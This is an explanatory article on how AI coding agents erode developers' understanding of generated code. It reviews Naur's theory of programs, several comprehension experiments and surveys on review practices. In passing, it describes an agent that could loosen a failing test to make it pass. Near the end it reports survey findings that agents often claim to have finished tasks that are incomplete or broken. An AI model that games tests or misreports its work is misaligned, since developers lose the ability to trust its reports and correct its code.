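# Interactive pair-programming interfaces for AI coding assistants: keeping the developer's understanding in step with generated code

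## What a developer has to understand, and how coding agents changed the work

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write code from a person's instructions. The most capable ones are now coding agents, which read a codebase (all the source files of a program), edit files and run commands over many steps to carry out one request. A developer can ask for a feature, leave the desk and come back to changes in thirty files. The developer is still responsible for those changes. When the program breaks, or a customer wants it to behave differently, somebody has to understand it well enough to decide what to do next. But an agent writes code much faster than a person can read it.

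Pair-programming interfaces are designed to help the developer's understanding keep up with the generated code. The name comes from pair programming, in which two developers work on one program together. An assistant with such an interface might state its plan before it edits, ask which of two designs the developer wants, or change course when the developer objects.

### The mental model of a program

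Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a mental model. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 studies of the mental models that programmers form. A model of a program covers what the program does and how its parts fit together, and it lets the developer reason about the program, predict its behaviour and explain it. Working developers also need to know why the program was built that way, so a mental model in the full sense consists of a developer's beliefs about all three, any of which can be false.

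Suppose an online shop's checkout waits two seconds before it retries a failed card payment. This behaviour is easy to see. The structure takes more reading, because the subscription system uses the same payment code and a change for one affects the other. The reason for the wait may not be in the files. Perhaps the card company sometimes reports a failure for a charge that went through, and needs a moment to correct the record. A developer who doesn't know this may delete the wait to make the checkout faster. The shop will then charge some customers twice, but the automated tests will still pass because they use a simulated card company.

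Developers use the same knowledge to debug (for example, to find the source of a double charge), to explain the fault to the accounts department, and to judge a change that somebody else proposes. Judging changes matters most with AI, because a developer who accepts generated code is mainly judging it.

Theories differ on whether programmers build these models by reading the lines and working up to their meaning, or by guessing what the code does and checking the guess against the lines. Heinonen and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed definition of understanding a program. This makes a loss of understanding harder to measure, since each experimenter has to choose a test.

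Developers keep most of their knowledge of code in their heads. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) reports on two surveys and eleven interviews with developers at Microsoft. The developers put great effort into finding out how code worked and why, by exploring it and interrupting teammates, but kept what they learned only in memory. They avoided design documents when they could, and the researchers judged those documents inadequate for explaining the reasons behind a design.

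### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) had already argued that problems like the one in the Microsoft result go deeper than lazy documentation. He held that the main product of programming is a theory held by the programmers, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

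Naur's best evidence is a story about a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B was capable and motivated, and had the full annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and access to group A for advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that would have wrecked the design and that ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

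His second case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and guidance from the producer, but still regularly got stuck on problems the first group could easily solve.

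Naur says a programmer who has the theory can go beyond the documents in three ways: explaining how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, justifying why each part is as it is, and responding well to a demand for change. His argument depends mostly on the third. Modifying a program well requires seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to rules, any more than they can the likeness between two faces or two tunes, so nobody can write the theory down in full. He also observed that a change usually has many correct implementations with the same visible behaviour, and that only someone who has the theory can tell which ones fit it and which are merely patched on.

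Naur therefore considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", though a few lines later he treated revival as possible but costly and likely to produce a different theory. He advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

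Two anecdotes can't establish an impossibility, and the step about rules is weaker now that computers recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written down the criteria. So it doesn't follow from Naur's premise that only people can grasp what a program is about. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses the conclusion, arguing that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, a program's theory has to be kept outside minds, chiefly in the code, where people and machines can inspect, run and check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead concludes from Naur's premises that the model cannot learn the theory and the programmer has to hold all of it. It also identifies a rival tradition, Donald Knuth's literate programming, in which the author writes a program as an explanation for human readers.

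An agent that opens an unfamiliar codebase is in roughly the same position as group B, because it has the text but not the people who wrote it. The agent may well get more out of the text than group B did, but the developer also needs some of the theory to decide whether a change is acceptable. The compiler story suggests that accurate documents won't be enough to give the developer that theory.

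### Autocomplete, chat assistants and agents

Developers used to build much of this understanding as a side effect of writing code. How much they still do depends on the tool. In *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, Lau and Guo (2025) compared 90 systems, 58 of them commercial products, and found that the field had moved from autocomplete (2021–22) through chat (2023–24) towards agents (2024–25).

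Autocomplete shows a suggestion in grey at the cursor, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. The developer still chooses the file, the location and the order of work, and sees the new code a few lines at a time.

A chat assistant answers questions and proposes code, which the developer must then place in the program. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analyses 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who mostly used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on a team project. One student said that without understanding ChatGPT's code "it would still be hard to integrate it". The student had to find the right spot, match the data types and avoid name clashes. This takes some understanding, but not much, and many of the students committed code they couldn't explain.

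A coding agent removes it. One request can set off many queries to the model, edits in different parts of the codebase, and commands on the developer's machine. In pair-programming terms, the agent takes over the driver's job of typing and leaves the developer only the navigator's job of following and questioning. By mid-2025 the major products offered all three modes in one editor, so a developer may press Tab to accept a suggestion and hand over a whole feature on the same day.

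### One run of an agent

Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the mechanism inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the request to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a tool call, which is an instruction to do something such as read a file or run a command. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message and no further call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop for its own agent, with "fix the failing tests" as the example request. A run of that kind goes roughly like this:

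1. The developer types the request. This is the cheapest moment to influence the result, by adding constraints or by choosing plan mode, a setting in which the agent investigates and proposes a plan but edits nothing until the developer approves.
2. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files and opens them. The developer can watch these calls go by, in some tools with a summary of the model's reasoning.
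3. The agent edits files. Claude Code first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the affected files to which the developer can return. In its Manual mode it also shows an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action. In Auto mode, where current versions start, a second program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the developer.
4. The agent runs the tests again and goes back to reading and editing if they fail. The developer can press Escape to stop it, or type a correction, which the agent picks up once the tool calls in progress have finished.
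5. The agent closes with a message, usually a short report of what it did and sometimes a question.
6. The developer looks at the diff, a display of the lines that the change adds, removes or alters, and keeps the work, asks for more or rolls it back. A checkpoint restores files only. It cannot undo a change to a live database or a deployed service.

Bolin notes that a single run can include hundreds of tool calls and that its main output is often the edited code rather than the closing message. A developer using Claude Code's default settings can therefore type one sentence and make no further decision until the diff arrives. That diff is the batch, the set of changes presented for acceptance at one time, and nothing in the loop limits its size.

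The agent makes the choices Naur cared about in the middle of its run. Suppose the failing test requires the shop's checkout to finish within one second. The agent could delete the two-second wait, move the retry into the background, or loosen the test. All three would make the test pass, but one would bring back the double charges. The diff shows which option the agent picked, but not the other two or whether the agent ever came across the reason for the wait.

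### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, described where this can lead in a blog post of 9 February 2026. Student teams in an entrepreneurship course were building software products quickly. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together. Storey calls this accumulated lack of understanding cognitive debt and links it directly to Naur, saying that the team had lost the theory of its own program.

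In a second post, on 18 February, Storey defined cognitive debt more precisely as the gap that builds up when a system's structure keeps changing and the team's shared understanding of how it works, why it works and how to change it falls behind. The term borrows from technical debt, the older metaphor for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower and more expensive. Technical debt is in the code, where a developer can inspect it and an agent can often clean it up, but cognitive debt is in people, so a team may not understand its own codebase even when the code is tidy and well tested. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds intent debt for goals and reasons that nobody recorded, and suggests that AI may reduce technical debt while making the other two grow faster.

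The student team is weak evidence. It is one team, described by its teacher, with no figures on how much of the code AI wrote, and students could always get into this state writing code by hand. Storey concedes that the gap existed before AI but argues that it now grows faster. Some of the post's readers objected that clear specifications and careful review would prevent the problem. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that when structure becomes easy to produce, even disciplined teams have to slow down on purpose. Controlled comparisons are better evidence, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents raised people's accuracy on a first task but harmed their understanding of the code.

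Several other terms mean nearly the same thing. Ahmad credits "comprehension debt" to the software developer Jason Gorman, and Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, treats it as a synonym for cognitive debt. Some researchers use "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for teams, but Ahmad applies "comprehension debt" to teams, so the distinction isn't consistent. "Epistemic debt" is a related term, and *Epistemological Debt* (2026), also drawing on Naur, defines its version as the gap between what a system does and what its maintainers can explain.

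The definitions differ in what they measure the shortfall against. Osmani compares the code that exists with the code that any human understands, which would count every throwaway script. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, defines cognitive debt more narrowly, as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. Nobody has understood the whole of a large system, and a team can manage well if the right colleague knows the right part. The narrower definition is also the fairer standard for an interface, since no design will get a developer to read everything an agent writes.

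## How much understanding is lost when AI writes the code

To measure how much AI contributes to cognitive debt, a study needs to test understanding and include a comparison group that did the same work with less AI help. Three experiments from 2026 did both. In the only one that used a coding agent, students who let the agent edit their code answered about 67% of the questions about that code correctly, compared with about 84% for students who wrote most of it themselves. The two experiments with chat assistants found gaps of about 15 and 9 percentage points. The tests differed too much to rank these results against each other.

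### Testing what someone understands

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) analysed 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. Most tested how factors such as variable names, comments or the reader's experience affected how well people understood a piece of code. The median study had 34 participants, and about half used only students. The AI experiments are ordinary by those standards. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reviewed the same 95 studies and found none that tested people on their own code. Researchers had mostly assumed that people understand what they write, an assumption that fails once a developer can hand in a working program that a model wrote.

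The usual tests measure different parts of a developer's mental model. For the online shop whose checkout waits two seconds before retrying a payment, a researcher could show the developer two versions of the retry code and ask which one is in the program, ask what the function is for, or ask what would happen without the wait. The researcher could also plant a bug for the developer to find, or ask for a new feature, such as support for a second card company. Only the question about removing the wait comes close to testing whether the developer knows why it is there. A developer could do well on all the other tests without knowing that the wait prevents double charges.

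In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers add features to an unfamiliar web application with a GitHub Copilot agent. Each developer then explained their process and how their solution worked, and the researchers checked the explanation of the solution against the submitted code. For eight of the ten, the test results and the explanations agreed. Of the other two, one passed most of the automated tests but couldn't explain the solution, while the other passed few of them but explained it well. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much the agent contributed to these results, but passing tests were an unreliable sign of understanding.

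The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well they think they understand. In two of the three main experiments, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. Self-reports of effort look less reliable. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read code with and without AI help while also responding to an unrelated signal, and slower responses meant a heavier mental load. AI help made the responses 11.2% slower, but participants didn't report a heavier load, and their answers about the code didn't improve.

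Finding people who do the same work without AI has become hard too. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran four pilots before their main experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In the first, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and in the second, about 25% still did after an explicit warning. They moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### An agent against a chatbot that gives only snippets

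In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving every participant an AI. They recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges for course credit and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. On average, the students had been coding for more than five years and had used AI to code for about 16 months.

Students had 50 minutes to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player takes two consecutive turns (A, A, B, B), and a player wins by filling a whole row or column. Diagonals don't count. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was and who had won. Students worked in three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's rules.

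The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. One was Aider, an open-source coding agent that edited the student's files, showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code. Its instructions were to refuse anything beyond syntax help and to give only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, which the student then had to adapt. The experiment therefore compares an agent with a deliberately restricted chatbot, which one student called "totally useless". A normal chat assistant would have written much more of the game.

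Agent users finished the game faster and met more of the requirements. Then came twelve questions that nobody had told them about. A second model, GPT-5.2, built the questions from each student's own code, and the students answered without seeing that code, apart from the snippets in the questions. There were four kinds:

- Students picked out which functions, page elements and styles existed in their program. Agent users scored 70% and chatbot users 79%.
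- They saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose the one from their own program. Agent users scored 59%, little better than guessing, and chatbot users 96%.
- They chose the best description of what a snippet was for. The scores were 63% and 86%.
- They predicted what would happen to the website if a particular line changed. The scores were 74% and 75%.

The averages over the four kinds are the 67% and 84% mentioned above. The researchers report a Cohen's *d* of more than 0.8 for the overall difference. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

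The biggest gap is to be expected, since a person who typed a line will recognise it. It is also the least worrying, because hardly any job requires a developer to tell their own wording from an equivalent version. The 23-point gap on purpose matters more, since someone who doesn't know what a function is for can't judge a change to it. There was no gap in predicting the effects of a change, the question closest to what Naur cared about. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved even though they didn't know the code. The second explanation seems likelier, because both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong and everyone could try out the game in a preview.

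The researchers compared questions from the two groups side by side and found no difference in difficulty, even though chatbot users had finished less of the game and so might have received easier ones. How much of the game a student had finished also barely predicted their comprehension score.

### Why similar extension scores can hide the loss

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game by adding a new way of winning (occupying all four corners), colouring the symbols red and blue, and adding a reset button. This time everyone had only the restricted chatbot, so former agent users had to work on the agent's code largely by themselves. The two groups did about equally well.

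Agent users mostly started with the better game, so the missing understanding may have done harm that this result doesn't show. A student whose game already handles turns and wins correctly can add a reset button fairly easily, while one whose board is half broken has to repair it first, however well they understand it.

Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effects of starting code and comprehension separately. The better starting code raised the agent group's extension scores by about 18 percentage points, and the weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20, so the effects nearly cancelled out. The comprehension estimate is the less certain of the two because researchers can't randomly assign students to understand their code. Whatever helped a student follow the program may also have helped them extend it, although the model controlled for each student's prior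 knowledge of web development.

If only the total matters, the agent left its users no worse off when they made three small additions to a small game. Their main JavaScript file averaged about 125 lines, and 20 minutes is long enough to read a good part of it. Weak comprehension would probably do more harm in a program too large to read in the time available, but we can't tell from this experiment.

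Students who knew more about web development built better games when they used the chatbot. With the agent, beginners' games were as accurate as those of stronger students, but the beginners still understood their games less well than the stronger students did. A teacher or manager who looks only at the finished program would not notice this difference in understanding.

### How the agent's users prompted and accepted edits

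Some agent users understood their code much better than others, and Balepur and colleagues looked for habits that were associated with higher scores. They sorted the prompts by style and recorded how each student accepted the agent's edits. The background column gives the average score on a web development quiz students took before starting.

| Habit | Students | Comprehension | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
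| **Prompting** | | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Copied the task description into the prompt | 25 | 0.654 | 0.668 |
| Reported faults for the agent to fix | 5 | 0.692 | 0.662 |
| Restated the task in terms of the code | 9 | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| **Accepting edits** | | | |
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
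| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

The gap between automatic acceptance (0.615) and file-by-file acceptance (0.777) is nearly as large as the gap between the agent and the chatbot. This doesn't establish that a tool should make people accept each file separately, because the students chose their own habits, and those who went file by file already knew more about web development. File-by-file acceptance still went with better comprehension after the researchers adjusted for that knowledge, but the groups are tiny and they overlap, because one student could use several habits in a session. Better understanding may also lead students to adopt these habits. It takes some understanding of a program to write "broadcast the status message to the paragraph under the heading", and a student who is following the code has more reason to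 look at each file.

The six students who asked for explanations had the lowest comprehension of any prompting group, despite a good background score. Perhaps they asked because they were already confused. Users may still not understand code that an agent can explain on request. Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the chatbot group's average, so careful reviewing was associated with less understanding than writing code.

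### Finding bugs in one's own code and in the model's

Oertel and colleagues, at the University of Rostock in Germany, tested what happens when people write code with no AI at all, which the results from the restricted chatbot don't show. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant went through every condition (a crossover design), so each person's results could be compared across conditions.

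Each participant solved one short Java problem by hand, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The problems were to strip the final line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each solution was a single method that had to pass a set of tests before the participant could move on. The researchers told participants that the experiment was about code quality and efficiency so that they wouldn't study their code unusually closely.

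The researchers then planted small errors, called mutations, in the finished code. For example, they changed a plus sign to a minus or shifted a number by one. Participants had to find four errors in the code they had written themselves, four in the code they had produced with the assistant, and five in a ready-made solution to the problem they had only read about.

| | Written by hand | Produced with the assistant | Never seen before |
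|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had produced with the assistant much better than a stranger's code, but somewhat less well than their own. They found 88.5% of the errors in their own code and 80% in the code produced with the assistant, a difference of about one error for every three programs. They also needed an estimated 22% less time per error in their own code, but with only 35 participants the plausible range is about 1% to 38%. The difference between the assistant's code and a stranger's is far more certain.

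Memory explains part of the advantage. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the assistant's code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as much as understanding. Both help someone debug an hour after writing the code, but memory for individual lines presumably fades faster than understanding of how the code works.

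Participants took about 25 minutes to write a solution by hand and about 14 and a half with the assistant, so they saved about ten minutes and lost 30 seconds in the search for errors. They also missed more errors when they used the assistant, and a missed error in working software can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with. Each solution was a single method, which is about the smallest piece of code a person could fail to understand. Three participants said they saw little or no difference on problems this small and expected a larger difference on larger ones.

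Participants who relied more on the assistant took longer per error. This held both for those who took more of their final code straight from the model and for those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, and people who did both were slower still. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it shows a correlation, as does the finding about students' prompting habits. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them described this as "Tests pass, zap, done," and called it a problem for their future self.

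The model was weak for 2026. For data protection reasons, the researchers ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on their own machine with its reasoning mode off. Given only the description of the grading problem, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trial runs, so participants often had to read its code and work out what was wrong. With a stronger model, they would have been spared this work and would probably have understood less, although the researchers point out that a stronger model's code might also be closer to what developers expect and easier to follow.

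### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin asked whether people still learn a skill when AI helps them use it for the first time. Their study at Anthropic had 52 participants, half with an AI assistant and half without. All had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program continue with other tasks while it waits for something slow, such as a download.

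Participants had 35 minutes for two exercises: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Both groups had instructions and web search. The AI group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering Trio's concepts, code reading and debugging.

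Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Cohen's *d* was 0.74, and if AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which is too small a difference to rule out chance, but everyone in that group completed the second exercise, while four people in the other group did not.

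The gap was widest on debugging questions, and the screen recordings suggest this is because participants with AI had less practice fixing errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the exercises, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some of those errors come from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as starting an asynchronous function without waiting for its result. Fixing one teaches a person how the library works, and they miss that practice when an assistant gets everything right the first time. Five participants in Rostock similarly said they knew where to look in hand-written code because they had already made the mistakes.

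Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Twelve of them relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their average scores were all below 40%:

- Four handed over all the coding. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%.
- Four began by asking questions but let the assistant write the second exercise. They scored 35%.
- Four kept sending their code back for the assistant to check or fix. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%, the worst result on both counts.

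Another twelve did much better:

- Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They scored 65% in 22 minutes.
- Three asked for code together with an explanation, and scored 68%.
- Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. They scored 86%.

The seven people who asked about concepts did about as well as people without AI and were slightly faster, so using an assistant need not reduce learning. The 86% comes from two people, too few to design a tool around. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that the patterns caused the scores. Curious people ask more questions and would probably learn more with any tool.

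Retyping the assistant's code didn't seem to help people understand it any better than pasting it. Those who retyped it took longer but scored about the same on the quiz. If that holds in larger samples, a tool that only makes developers type more will waste their time.

### Why the results differ

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no clear loss of understanding when students used GitHub Copilot. In the experiment, 15 graduate students each added two features to an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines, the first by hand and the second with Copilot. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 by hand. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment, with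 21 participants, in which Alakmeh and colleagues also found no major difference.

Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Everyone also used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same application, and that familiarity could have raised the Copilot scores and hidden a loss.

| Experiment | Participants | AI help | Compared with | Tested on | Score with AI / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
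| *(Im)Paired Programming* | 54 students | Agent, GPT-4.1 | Chatbot limited to snippets | Their own program | 67% / 84% |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and professionals | Chat, Qwen3-32B | No AI | Errors planted in their own code | 80% / 88.5% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chat, GPT-4o | No AI | A library new to them | 50% / 67% |
| *Faster but Not Wiser* | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | No AI | An existing codebase | 48% / 52% (no clear difference) |

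Part of the variation comes from what the participants were supposed to understand. In the sports application, nearly all the code was somebody else's in both conditions, and writing about 80 lines by hand teaches a person a limited amount about the other 3,700. People who build a whole program by hand learn most of it as they write, so they can lose more understanding by having AI write it. Knowing a library is also separate from understanding code that uses it. A developer who knows Trio thoroughly can have no idea how an agent used it, and being able to follow the agent's code line by line doesn't guarantee being able to use Trio in the next project. An interface that explains each change might help developers understand the generated code but do little to teach them the library.

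The kind of tool probably matters too. People using a chat assistant still have to write the question, place the code and run it. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more because they leave out most of these steps. The agent experiment found a large loss, but its comparison group used an assistant designed to force them to write. None of these experiments compared an agent with an ordinary chat assistant on the same task, so their expectation is reasonable but untested.

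It's harder to say whether professionals lose less understanding than students. Anthropic describes the participants in the Trio study as mostly junior, but more than half of them reported at least seven years of coding experience, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Among the students who built the game, those with more background knowledge understood their code better with either assistant. Experience seems to improve understanding without removing the loss. Motivation might also matter. The students worked for course credit and the Trio participants for a flat $150, and none of them would have to maintain the code. Professionals who expect to be called when the program breaks might read it more carefully. The Trio participants knew they would be quizzed, which may have reduced their loss, but the students and the Rostock participants did not.

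### Months of work on a large codebase

All these experiments tested one person working alone on a small task, within minutes or hours of finishing it. Storey's students lost track of their program as a team over seven or eight weeks. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on that scale. The loss might be larger there, because each batch of code builds on earlier batches that nobody understood. It might also be smaller, because developers who keep working on a program read it, debug it and answer questions about it, and people forget hand-written code as well.

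The consequences of lost understanding are even less well known. Among the 95 older studies, Wyrich and colleagues found none that examined the effects of better or worse comprehension. The extension task in *(Im)Paired Programming* provides some initial evidence. When participants made three small additions to a small game, a better first draft roughly made up for a large loss of understanding. No one knows how many outages, security holes or abandoned features result from a 17-point gap on a quiz.

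The models tested were also less advanced than those of late 2026. Agents that rarely make mistakes would give developers fewer reasons to look at the code, but developers might then need to understand less of it. The interfaces were basic too. Balepur and colleagues gave their agent diffs and summaries but no plan mode, which they list among the features future experiments should test. Their figures come from an agent that started work as soon as it received a prompt and left the student to decide how closely to look at the code.

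## Why developers accept code they have not understood

An agent often produces more code than the developer has time to read, and the developer can judge the result without opening the files. Once the tests pass and the preview works, reading the code can seem unnecessary, even though the diff marks every changed line. Developers who answer many approval prompts a day may also start to approve them out of habit.

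### Checking the app instead of the code

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and let an AI write the code. They recorded eleven students' screens and used electroencephalography (EEG) to measure the students' electrical brain activity through the scalp.

Each student worked for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot's chat assistant and for 20 minutes with the Cursor agent. They spent one session on a project of their own and the other on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf. Five used the agent on their own project and the chat assistant on the speedgolf application, and six did the reverse. The researchers then split the sessions into cycles, each covering what a student checked between one prompt and the next.

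| | Own project, chat | Own project, agent | Unfamiliar code, chat | Unfamiliar code, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Students with usable EEG | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Cycles in which they read code | 73% | 29% | 62% | 34% |
| Median cognitive load (0 = resting level) | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Students in both groups read code about half as often with the agent as with the chat assistant, and almost every student read it less. They looked at the running app in 83% of cycles with the agent, compared with 47% with chat. In the most common cycle with the agent, they went straight from the prompt to the app. They asked how the code worked in nearly a quarter of their chat prompts, compared with 6% of their agent prompts on the unfamiliar code and none on their own projects.

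Some of this difference comes from the tools. Chat assistant users have to open the code to apply a change, while the researchers had asked the students to let the agent make the changes. The researchers also counted reading a diff as reading the AI's output, so the 29% and 34% leave out any changed lines that students saw only in a diff. Still, the students mostly didn't open the code when they no longer had to.

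The brain measures are harder to interpret. The researchers estimated motivation by comparing alpha waves over the left and right sides of the forehead. Relatively more activity on the left is associated with a tendency to approach a task, and more on the right with a tendency to withdraw from it. On students' own projects, the median was close to neutral with the agent (−0.04) and leaned towards approach with chat (0.38). Schutz and colleagues take the neutral readings as a sign of indifference to the outcome, which they call "interest atrophy".

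The study estimated cognitive load from the ratio of theta waves at the front of the head to alpha waves further back, which rises as a task demands more of working memory. On students' own projects, this ratio was about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and about twice with chat. The extra load came mainly while students were writing prompts and checking the app.

Eleven people are enough to detect a change as large and consistent as the drop in reading, but too few to estimate its size among professionals or over months on one codebase. The EEG results are weaker still, because the headset recorded no usable signal in two sessions. The figures for the agent on students' own projects therefore come from three people, while the chat figures come from six different people. The 7,924 two-second recordings don't make up for having so few participants, so the researchers ran no statistical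 tests on the EEG data. The study recorded where people looked but didn't test their comprehension.

### More code than anyone can review

The students had small tasks and could have read most of the changes. Professionals often have more code to read. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in April 2026 that AI generated, and engineers approved, 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure doesn't measure how closely the engineers read what they approved.

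In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers about this directly. They surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and received 583 submissions. They kept 203 and discarded the rest as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, mostly in the United States. Half used agents every day, most often Claude Code.

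Of these developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents generate. More than half found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and about half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The developers also rated ten supervision activities, and 59% said that understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was very or extremely demanding, the highest share for any activity.

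Half of the developers surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The share who approve such code may be higher, since the question gave only one reason for doing so. Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others tended to agree more, but the correlation is weak (about 0.2) and doesn't establish a cause.

These are self-reports from people who chose to answer a survey about agents. Most also said that agents reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort their tasks required (72%). Reviewing can still be demanding, because a developer may do less work overall but find the remaining work harder.

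Each fault that a careful reviewer finds in an agent's code leads to another round of reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some said that whenever they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review the whole change again, because the agent might have altered other parts of the code.

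One of the 17 still read and approved every line. This developer worked on part of a larger system and attended meetings where other people's decisions depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Having to answer colleagues' questions may be a stronger reason to understand code than a general sense of responsibility for it.

### Tests, plans and quick looks

Most of the others used quicker checks instead of reading all the code. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one thought that if people could guarantee the tests, they could treat the source code as "a complete black box". But tests are hard to guarantee. The online shop's tests, for instance, pass whether or not the checkout waits before retrying a payment. An agent may also write the tests itself, so a misunderstanding of the request can end up in both the tests and the code.

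It's hard to tell how common this reliance on tests is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, while 56% said they inspected diffs. Seventeen interviews can show that some developers rely on tests and how they justify it, but the survey is better evidence of how many do.

Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read the agent's plan carefully, then assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed function names, summaries and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd. A summary can help a developer decide where to look, but the agent that wrote the code also wrote the summary. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often reported finishing a task when parts were missing or broken.

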